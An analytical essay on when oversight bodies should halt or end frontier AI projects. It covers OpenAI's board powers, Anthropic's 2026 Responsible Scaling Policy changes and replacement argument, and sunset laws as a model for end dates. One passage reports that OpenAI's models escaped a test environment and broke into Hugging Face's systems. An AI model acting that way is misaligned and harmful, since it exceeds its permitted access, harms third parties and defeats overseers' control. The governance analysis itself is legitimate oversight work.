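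OpenAI's later statements support the same conclusion. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, proposed shared safety standards but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Executives who believe competition has these benefits have a reason to keep competing, even with a careful rival.

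Altman's principles do not revoke the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But OpenAI seems unlikely to act on the clause unless somebody forces it to. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

### What a threat of closure can win

An oversight body's power to close a project can matter even if the body never uses it, because managers may agree to its smaller demands to avoid closure.

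Suppose an oversight body asks for three more months of safety testing. Management would lose 10 units of value, in sales and prestige, from the delay and 100 from closure. If it refuses, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the body then closes the project. This exceeds the loss from the delay only when the probability is above 10%, so management concedes only if it thinks closure is more than 10% likely.

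The threshold changes with the size of the demand and with what management would really lose.

| Demand | Cost of conceding | Cost of closure | Management concedes if closure seems likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Giving up the main product | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| More testing, when managers could continue at another company | 10 | 20 | 50% |

A threat of closure therefore works better for winning small concessions than large ones. It is also weaker if the managers can work elsewhere. In November 2023, Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and Brockman, so the end of OpenAI might have harmed the two men much less than it seemed.

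Management also has to believe that the body would carry out its threat to close the project. Suppose the body scores closure at 0. If it scores continuing without the extra tests at −30, it has reason to close the project. If it scores continuing without them at +20, closing the project would go against its own judgement, and managers who know this will refuse to run the tests.

Managers cannot see these scores and have to guess them. A remark like Toner's gives them evidence, because a director who thinks that a collapse could serve the mission is more likely to risk one. The body has to reassure managers as well as threaten them, because if they expect a 20% chance of closure whether or not they run the tests, they lose 10 by conceding and gain nothing.

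The argument also assumes that the body has the legal power to do what it threatens. Closing OpenAI or Anthropic needs shareholders' votes, so managers there can reasonably think the chance of closure is close to zero, however determined the directors are. A threat to stop development or replace directors is more believable where the body can carry it out alone.

### The case for graduated powers

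Critics object that a body with only one drastic power will never use it. The example supports them. Hardly anyone would close a company for refusing three months of testing, so managers could refuse that demand and many others like it without much risk of closure. Each refusal might be too small to justify closure, even if together they made the project unsafe.

The body should have a series of increasingly severe powers: demanding information, delaying a release, halting a training run and ending the project. Suppose management would lose 15 units from a delay and thinks the body is 80% likely to impose one if management refuses to run the tests. The expected loss from refusing is 12, which is more than the 10 management would lose by running them. The threat is believable because a delay would do the mission little harm.

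The delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has imposed offer some evidence that this works. Kolter testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. Many other times, its requests for information or data before a final review also delayed a model. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or why the committee acted, so it is hard to know whether the delays did the company much harm.

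Milder powers depend on the body knowing what is happening inside the project. Natasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board with Toner, testified that OpenAI's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. OpenAI's overseers may still not be fully informed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Not For Private Gain campaign could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind, and it found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff.

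Directors with a long series of milder powers can also use them to avoid deciding whether to end the project. They could delay one model after another without ever asking whether the company should be building them. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would show that a measure had failed and which step would follow. The power to end the project still matters, because without it a rich company could treat every delay as a business expense.

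### The cost in investors and staff

A project may be harder to fund and staff if its oversight body has the power to end it. OpenAI argued in its 2025 court filing that its structure made it harder to attract investment and skilled people, since every significant competitor could offer conventional shares. Some investors had demanded the right to withdraw their money, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

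Not For Private Gain replies that the structure's competitive disadvantages are intentional. Staying ahead helps OpenAI's mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI building AGI first, and the campaign thinks the main reason to believe this was the nonprofit control that OpenAI wanted to remove.

OpenAI's old structure did not deter everyone. From 2019, investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake as a result. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 on those terms. But investors may have accepted the risk because they thought the board would never use its power to end the project. If so, the same power would deter more investment once they took it seriously. A body could reduce this effect by publishing the conditions under which it would end the project, since investors can price a known risk more easily than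 directors' unlimited discretion.

Staff are a harder problem than money. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned. If employees learn only in a crisis that the board may end the project, many will feel betrayed, and they can take their skills to a competitor. A body that wants to be able to use this power should explain it to people before they join.

### Should a small board hold this power?

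Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote after Altman's dismissal that the directors' beliefs "could have set back the world's path to the tremendous benefits" of AI. He was complaining about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to which Toner had ties. Regardless of the movement's merits, his complaint raises a fair question about why a few unelected people should decide something so important. Altman's own principles call for democratic processes in key decisions about AI.

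The process that led to Altman's dismissal in 2023 gives some reason for worry. Sutskever called it rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and admitted relying on second-hand information. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, or consulted investors or customers. A board that decided to end a project this way could easily make a mistake it could not reverse.

But taking the power away from the board would leave the decision with executives and investors, who are also unelected and who profit if the project continues. Under nonprofit law, the attorneys general can at least hold directors to the mission. One reasonable arrangement would let the board stop the work at once but have a public official review the decision before it became permanent.

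The board would also have to be independent of the company. Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director without a seat on the company's board, as the restructuring agreements required. The Foundation has 11 directors, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements. Christiano and Kolter, the other director without a company seat, would need the votes of at least four directors who also sit on the company's board to reach a majority of six.

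### When this view calls for an ending

People who hold this view do not need to think that closure is often right. Their argument supports ending a project only under demanding conditions:

- The mission is an outcome, and the project's managers cannot rewrite it to suit themselves.
- The project makes that outcome less likely than ending it would, even after allowing for others who might take up the work.
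- Milder measures have failed, or there is good reason to think that they would fail.
- The body has its own evidence and has heard the managers' case.
- The body would still prefer an ending if the threat of one won no concessions.
- Somebody outside the project can review the decision.

OpenAI's board did not meet these conditions in November 2023. By Toner's own account, the dispute was about trust in the chief executive rather than AI safety, and the board chose the milder measure of dismissing him. Her remark would have justified closing OpenAI only if the directors also had evidence that the company's survival would be worse for humanity than its collapse.

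## The view that a careful project should continue because others would replace it

An oversight body can conclude that its project is dangerous and still have a reason to let it continue. If the project ended, less careful developers might take up the work and leave the world in more danger.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used versions of this argument since 2023, first to explain why it builds powerful AI at all. In 2026 it used the argument to explain why it would no longer promise to pause on its own.

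### Why a careful developer would build powerful AI

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on the most capable, or "frontier", models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers would also need large models to produce convincing evidence that such models are dangerous.

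Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude publicly once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic later became one of the leading AI developers. A critical essay, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models.

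Anthropic also said that if AI safety proved unsolvable, it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. If the problem were nearly that hard, the response could include halting AI progress while safety research continued. Anthropic warned that such a situation might be hard to spot, and that it should assume it might be in one until it had enough evidence to the contrary. It did not promise to close, or name a finding that would make it stop.

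Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put more weight on the company's influence over its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

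### What Anthropic removed from its policy in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which described a temporary pause in training. The policy therefore never committed Anthropic to ending a project for good, but it applied regardless of what competitors did.

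Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risks and explains why the benefits justify them |
| If competitors carry on | Anthropic still pauses | Anthropic may take this into account |
| Strictest safeguards | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to follow them alone |
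| Commitment to delay | Whenever safeguards fall behind | Only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or its competitors have strong safety measures |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

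Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new version. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had judged that the highest level of security against state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

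Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a commercial motive and said the announcement showed that Anthropic was "open for business". Both explanations could be true, since a company that expects to fall behind if it pauses also expects to lose money.

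Anthropic took a similar position on slowing down the most advanced AI work. In June 2026, it warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, a pause by one company would mostly pass the lead to whoever kept going.

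In Anthropic's October stock-market filing, Mowshowitz found only one step towards slowing down that the company would take alone: giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. He also found a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without achieving recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

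### A condition for ending the project

An oversight body can test the replacement argument by writing it as a condition with four quantities:

- *h* is the risk that the project adds to the world.
- *s* is the share of its work that others would take up if it ended.
- *k* is the risk of each unit of their work, compared with the project's own. If they are equally careful, *k* is 1.
- *b* is the protection that the world would lose with the project, such as its safety research and its influence on standards and laws.

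Ending the project removes *h*, but it adds the risk from the replacement work and loses the protection. It lowers the total risk only if

*h* > *s* × *k* × *h* + *b*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project adds 2 units of risk, its replacements would be 1.5 times as dangerous per unit of work, and ending it would remove protection worth 0.3 units of risk. If others took up half the work, they would add 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5 units. Including the lost protection, ending the project would add 1.8 units and remove 2, lowering the total risk by 0.2. If others took up 80% of the work, ending the project would add 2.7 units and raise the total risk by 0.7.

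The table shows the reduction in total risk from ending the project, with a negative number for an increase.

| Share of work taken up | Equally careful replacements (*k* = 1) | Less careful replacements (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 100% | −0.3 | −1.3 |

If the replacements are less careful, the break-even share is about 57%. An oversight body therefore only needs to judge whether others would take up more or less than that, without forecasting the exact share. But small disagreements can reverse the answer. A director who estimated the share at 50% would vote to end the project, while one who estimated it at 65% would vote to continue.

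### Who makes the estimates

The values of *s* and *k* depend on how companies and governments would react to something that has not happened, so it matters who estimates them. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts write a report on the risks, and the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve it. If Anthropic defends a decision partly by citing the risks that other developers impose anyway, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If that defence plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This gives the trustees a say they do not have under the company's share structure, although the board can change the policy after consulting them.

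The people making the first estimates would gain from a high one. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns shares worth more than $20 billion, and its employees hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake, but they would be judging figures from people who do. They also know that the founders could dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved.

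In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, who would all have strong reasons to speed up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) similarly asked whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

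A conflict of interest does not make the estimate wrong. Anthropic's researchers could join its rivals, and its suppliers could rent the same computers to somebody else, so a high value of *s* is plausible. (A later section examines whether halted research has moved elsewhere in other fields.)

The evidence for a high *k* is more mixed. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, *k* is close to 1. In the illustration, ending the project would then help slightly even if others took over 80% of the work.

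Amodei's strongest case for a high *k* concerns authoritarian states. He argues that if companies in democracies do not build powerful AI, they may leave it to those states. A dictatorship might be far more dangerous than a rival company, but other governments can also make it harder for a dictatorship to take up the work. Amodei supports export controls on the technology. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argued in his second essay that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Both points reduce *s* for the replacement he fears most.

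The loss of protection, *b*, also depends on what the oversight body ends. If it dissolved Anthropic, the company's safety researchers would no longer work together. If it only stopped the training of more capable models, they could keep studying existing ones, which Amodei describes as an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Their findings would become less useful as other companies' models advanced, but the initial loss would be much smaller.

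Anthropic's presence may also cause harm that its supporters leave out of *b*. Amodei accepts that a leading company can influence others more but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself, and that it could set a good example from second place. If the harm from acceleration outweighed the protection Anthropic provides, *b* would be negative, and ending the project could help even if others were likely to replace it.

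An oversight body could reduce the conflict of interest by asking outsiders to estimate all four quantities. Version 3.0 sets useful standards for outside reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. But it requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that could greatly accelerate research and its public version omits important information.

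### Could the argument ever tell a project to stop?

If *s* × *k* is 1 or more and the project provides any protection, the condition can never hold. In the illustration, this happens once others would take up two thirds of the work. Suppose they would take up 80%, and the oversight body discovers that the project is ten times as dangerous as it thought, so that *h* is 20 rather than 2. The harm from ending the project then grows from 0.7 to 4.3, because in the formula the replacement work becomes ten times as dangerous too.

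If an oversight body assumes that others would replace a careful project, the case for continuing will seem stronger as the danger grows. The body should therefore check whether competitors would reproduce the danger. If the danger comes from the project's own poor security or a flawed training method, they may not, and the body has good reason to end the project. If the danger comes from the technology itself, ending one project may achieve little unless others stop as well.

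Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay fit this reasoning. It will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risks if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one (*s* is low for now). It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risks (*k* is low). Because both commitments require good evidence, Anthropic is free to continue when it is uncertain about its competitors. In 2023 it had put the burden of proof the other way, saying that it should assume the situation might be hopeless until it had evidence otherwise.

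In his second essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The replacement argument alone does not support that promise, because Anthropic's withdrawal would not prevent the disaster if rivals carried on.

The promise makes sense if Anthropic expects its decision to influence others, or if it thinks building such a system would be wrong even if others were doing it too. Many people would refuse on similar grounds to help make a weapon for a massacre, even if someone else would take their place. An oversight body can reasonably take the same position, but it should say so, because no estimate of *s* or *k* would then change its decision.

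The replacement argument also lets every developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. For example, two equally careful companies might each add 2 units of risk and 0.3 units of protection, with nobody else able to do the work. If either closed, the other would take over all its work, so each can correctly say that closing alone would achieve nothing. If both closed, the world would avoid 4 units of risk and lose only 0.6 units of protection. So the argument can be sound for each company and still be a bad reason for the industry to continue. An oversight body that accepts the argument has a reason to seek an agreement with other companies' oversight bodies, or to ask a government to impose binding rules on all the companies.

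### What a public ending might change

In the formula, rivals take up the abandoned work but otherwise behave as before. Anthropic's history suggests that a company's public decisions can change what its rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic believes that the principles behind these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Dropping a commitment may also discourage rivals from making one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders asking, after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

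A small effect on rivals could outweigh the direct effect of ending the project. In the illustration with 80% replacement, ending the project raises the risk by 0.7 units. If other developers already add 18 units between them, and the ending persuaded them to take precautions that cut this by 5%, the world would avoid 0.9 units, which is more than the 0.7 added and enough to make the ending worthwhile.

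But the mechanism Amodei describes depends on Anthropic continuing to compete for staff and customers, which it could not do after closing. A closure would have to influence other developers by persuading people that the danger was real. Directors who ended a project quietly, or when it was already losing money, would probably persuade nobody. Directors would have a better chance if they published the evidence behind their decision and the company was visibly giving up a profitable business.

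Even then, governments might not respond. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, although the political mood has since shifted somewhat. By November, the White House had endorsed steps similar to outside evaluation and had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, had also responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down.

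A company can test such support before giving anything up by publicly offering to stop if named rivals do the same. Anthropic took a similar position in June and planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rivals to discuss a coordinated slowdown, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An offer would be more convincing if it named the companies that had to agree, the conditions for starting and lifting the pause, and who would check compliance. Without those details, Anthropic can always conclude that the conditions have not been met.

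Ending a project can also delay the work, even if others eventually take up all of it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, but a company that is far ahead could also cause a delay by stopping alone, since its rivals may need a year to reach the same point. If they are only weeks behind, stopping alone would delay the work very little.

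### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

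The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

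The signatories did not ask Anthropic to close, and they acknowledged that its rivals are racing too. Somebody could sign the statement and still think that closing Anthropic would do no good. But if the charges are right, the case for keeping it open is weaker. A company that has relaxed its own pledges and lobbied against strong laws provides less protection than it claims, so *b* is smaller. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". An oversight body runs that risk if it lets the company's leaders estimate the danger from their competitors.

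The accusation that Anthropic weakened its pledges is well founded, since the company dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Saying it did so quietly is less fair, because it announced the change and published its reasons.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. The next day, Amodei said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. NPR reported this as a response to concerns about the share sale, not to the statement. Amodei's promise is stronger than the one in the stock-market filing, which makes slowing down depend on the rest of the industry. He did not explain what Anthropic would do if less careful rivals overtook it while it waited.

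## The view that the end should be set in advance by a date

Supporters of end dates want a project to stop on a fixed date unless somebody votes to renew it. Directors who accept the replacement argument can find a reason to continue their project every year, and those who reject it may continue anyway because they would lose colleagues, income and standing if the project closed. Supporters doubt that better evidence alone would change this.

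When opinion is divided, the default determines the outcome. Suppose an oversight board has nine members and needs five votes to act. Three want to end the project, three want to continue it, and three are undecided and abstain. If ending the project requires a vote, the motion fails with three votes and the project continues. If continuing requires a vote, that motion also fails with three votes and the project ends.

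An end date also shifts the burden of proof. Critics who want to close a project usually have to show that it is dangerous, which often requires information that only its managers have. If the project ends on a set date unless it is renewed, the managers have to show that it should continue.

### The first sunset laws

American reformers developed this idea for government agencies. William O. Douglas, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission before he joined the Supreme Court, proposed a ten-year life for regulatory agencies. He thought an agency did its creative work in its first decade and then tended to become "a prisoner of the bureaucracy". According to Licata's February 1977 magazine article *Sunset Laws*, President Franklin Roosevelt was reportedly amused and ignored the suggestion.

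Reformers also worried that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. Richard Olney, a nineteenth-century railroad lawyer, had urged industry executives to stop opposing the new Interstate Commerce Commission because in time it would share their views. Supporters of end dates hoped that regular reviews would expose such relationships.

In 1969, the political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, under which laws would expire. The campaign group Common Cause took up the idea, but Lowi later complained that the group's reformers cared mainly about efficiency and keeping agencies short-lived. He had wanted the approaching expiry to make people rewrite vague laws using what they had learned from ten years of applying them.

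Common Cause's Colorado chapter conceived the first state sunset law, and a Denver lawyer, Craig Barnes, coined the name. Governor Richard Lamm signed the law on 22 April 1976. It scheduled 39 boards and commissions to expire over six years, and the legislature could renew each one for six more. These bodies regulated occupations ranging from barbers to hearing aid dealers. Florida and Louisiana soon followed, and Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977. Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) counted 35 states with sunset laws.

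Congress was more cautious, and in 1972 it gave federal advisory committees a two-year life unless the government renewed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* calls this perhaps the first federal example. Senator Edmund Muskie later proposed a much broader law. An editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record reported that powerful committee chairmen opposed it because they had cosy relationships with the agencies they supervised. People who benefit from existing bodies may therefore resist an end date as firmly as they would closure.

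### How Texas decides whether to keep an agency

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the state's process:

1. A statute gives the agency an expiry date. The Legislature can renew the agency for up to 12 years at a time.
2. Nearly two years before the Legislature has to decide, the agency submits an evaluation of its own work, including its problems.
3. The commission's staff examine the agency, usually for three to eight months, and publish a report. Until then, anyone can send them comments in confidence.
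4. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a public hearing. The agency responds to the report, and anyone may testify.
5. The commissioners vote on whether to recommend keeping the agency, abolishing it or merging it with another, and on any changes to how it works.
6. The Legislature debates a bill based on the recommendations, which it can amend or reject. The governor can veto the bill.
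7. If no bill becomes law, the agency has up to a year to wind down. It keeps its full powers until the end, then hands its property and records to another state agency.

The Texas staff start by asking "is the state agency still needed?", whereas auditors usually ask whether an agency has spent its money properly and obeyed the law. The staff consider how far the agency has solved the problem it was set up to address, so an agency can expire because it has succeeded. They also consider whether a less restrictive method would protect the public well enough.

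The review criteria now include how an agency uses AI and how it oversees AI use by the people under its jurisdiction. A licensing board that ignored how its licence holders used AI could get a worse review. The criteria don't cover whether any AI system should continue to exist.

Another part of the Texas law would be a poor model for AI. It requires reviewers of an agency that licenses an occupation to ask whether the agency protects the public from "present and recognizable harm", and it excludes "speculative threats". The test is sensible for a board that licenses barbers, but a body set up to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to pass it because the harm would not yet have happened.

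### How many agencies end

Most agencies survive their reviews. Texas has completed 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 whose functions it transferred or consolidated, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. About 7% of reviews led to outright abolition, and 16% to abolition of either kind. The share of agencies that closed is higher, because Texas has reviewed many of them more than once.

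Endings have also been rare in recent years. In July 2017, *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) put the totals at 38 abolished and 46 consolidated. Over the next eight years, four more were abolished and eight more were consolidated.

Texas Policy Research complains in *Understanding the Sunset Advisory Commission in Texas* that many of the abolished agencies were small and insignificant, while the state often merged larger ones. The group wants leaner government and so tends to treat an agency's survival as a failure. Texas may still need its larger agencies, and the number of closures can't show whether the right agencies closed.

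But lawmakers often won't let the default take effect for an important agency. In 2009, the Texas Legislature failed to pass the bill to continue the state's transport department and needed a special session to save it. The same thing happened in 2017 to the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and to four boards that licensed mental health professionals. The governor called another special session, and the Medical Board still exists.

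Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical functions, and in 2025 the Legislature passed neither of the two bills that would have continued it. The commission closed that September, but the lottery continued because a separate law moved it to the state's licensing department. The lottery now has its own expiry date, in September 2029.

The process seems better at ending particular programmes. In two recent legislative sessions, it eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals. They included licences for cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers. This fits deLeon's ranking, in which programmes are easier to end than organisations.

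Texas also uses the reviews to change the agencies it keeps. Since 2001, about 80% of the statutory changes the commission proposed have become law. The Mercatus Center study *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature influence over agencies. An expiry date works much like an oversight body's threat to close a project, which may bring about changes even if the body never carries it out.

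### Do sunset laws shrink government?

The Texas commission's reviews have, by its own estimate, produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on the commission. That is about $27 million a year, a small sum for a government the size of Texas's. The estimate does not show whether the state employs fewer people than it would have without the reviews.

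Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, used about 60 years of data to study the economic effects of state sunset laws. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a 27% rise in economic output per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The study measured output rather than public spending or staff.

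Laws like Colorado's, which began with 39 regulatory boards, seem unlikely to have made a state a quarter richer. The average effect shrank meaningfully when the researchers excluded states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states showed negative effects. The timing of the gains may be more informative than their size. The gains tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt attributes this to early reviews clearing a backlog of low-value agencies, after which the remaining agencies learned how to survive a review.

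By the 1990s, several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits of agencies' performance. Critics had come to see the laws as a blunt tool that achieved little when agencies faced no real chance of closing. Licata had warned in 1977 that legislators might not have time to examine every agency properly, so renewal could become routine. Agencies might even hire more people to prepare for their reviews, which would make government larger.

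### An AI commission with an end date

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ended on a date set in advance, although it was an advisory body and did not oversee a project. Congress created it in the defence act for 2019 to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security (Federal Register, 2020).

According to LexBlog, the commission was originally due to deliver its final report and close in October 2020. Congress amended the founding law in the following year's defence act, and the commission closed on 1 October 2021. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reported that by then it had produced five reports and more than 19 of its recommendations had gone into a defence act. The government arranged for a university library to archive its work.

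The commission ended fairly well. It had a limited task, and when it finished, its members didn't have to vote to end their own roles. The extension was short and gave them time to complete the work. But few people had much to lose from the closure. An end date for a company with thousands of staff and billions of dollars in contracts would meet far more resistance.

The commission's closure also shows how hard it is to choose an end date years in advance. When Congress wrote the founding law in 2018, it could not have known that the commission would close 14 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI policy far more urgent for most lawmakers.

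### A time-limited agreement to build AGI

Researchers have proposed an end date for a much more powerful body. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft treaty for a joint project led by the United States. Member countries would agree not to train the most advanced models without the project's approval. The treaty would be interim, and members would have to settle definitive terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

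Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason for a time limit that resembles Lowi's. It argues that governing the world after AGI is a very hard problem, and that people will design better institutions once they have thought about it longer and have AGI to help them. It concludes that the founders should avoid fixing the rules permanently.

Forethought takes the idea from Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite communications network. Governments founded it in 1964 on interim terms, which appear in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). They aimed to have definitive terms in force by 1 January 1970, but agreed that the interim terms would last until the definitive ones replaced them. The definitive terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late,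 according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

Intelsat therefore had a deadline for renegotiation but no real sunset clause. The interim terms stayed in force after the deadline passed, so any government that preferred them lost nothing by waiting.

The same weakness could matter much more in an AGI project. Forethought's draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, which determines the votes, and so could decide most questions alone. Amending the treaty would take two thirds of the votes, so the other members, with at most 48%, could not do it without the United States. If the interim terms continued after the deadline, the United States could keep its majority by rejecting every alternative.

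The members could prevent this by agreeing that all training of new models would stop at the deadline until they had settled new terms. The United States would then lose by stalling, but it would also have less reason to join, and Forethought proposed giving it a majority because it might not join otherwise.

Even that deadline could come too late. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI might quickly become powerful enough to act as a world government. If it did, whoever controlled the project might not need the other members' agreement five years later.

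### What should expire

State sunset laws usually set an end date for the regulator. If a board that licenses guard dog trainers expires, people can go on training guard dogs without a licence. An AI law copied from these statutes could likewise end the oversight body and let the project continue, unless the date applied to the project itself.

| What expires | What happens if nobody acts | Who needs to win a vote |
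|---|---|---|
| The project's permission to operate | The project stops and its oversight continues | The developer |
| The oversight body | The project continues without that oversight | Supporters of oversight |
| Both on the same day | The project stops, and nobody oversees the wind-down | The developer and supporters of oversight |

Setting an end date for the oversight body but not for the project helps a developer that wants less supervision. The developer then only has to stop a renewal bill from passing, rather than persuade a legislature to abolish the body. According to Mulverhill, only about 20% of bills in the Texas Legislature pass. Sunset bills pass much more often, because lawmakers know what will happen if those bills fail. But a bill to renew an AI regulator with powerful opponents might be less likely to pass than other sunset bills.

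A fixed term can still be better than no legal protection. Britain's AI Security Institute has none, but if Parliament set it up by statute for ten years, ministers would ordinarily need another Act to close it before the term ended.

How firmly an end date binds a project depends largely on who can change it. If the date is in a Delaware company's charter, the board and shareholders can ordinarily amend it. At Anthropic, the founders' majority of the general vote would give them great influence over whether such a date was kept. An end date in a government licence would be harder for the company to remove.

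### Renewal, lobbying and timing

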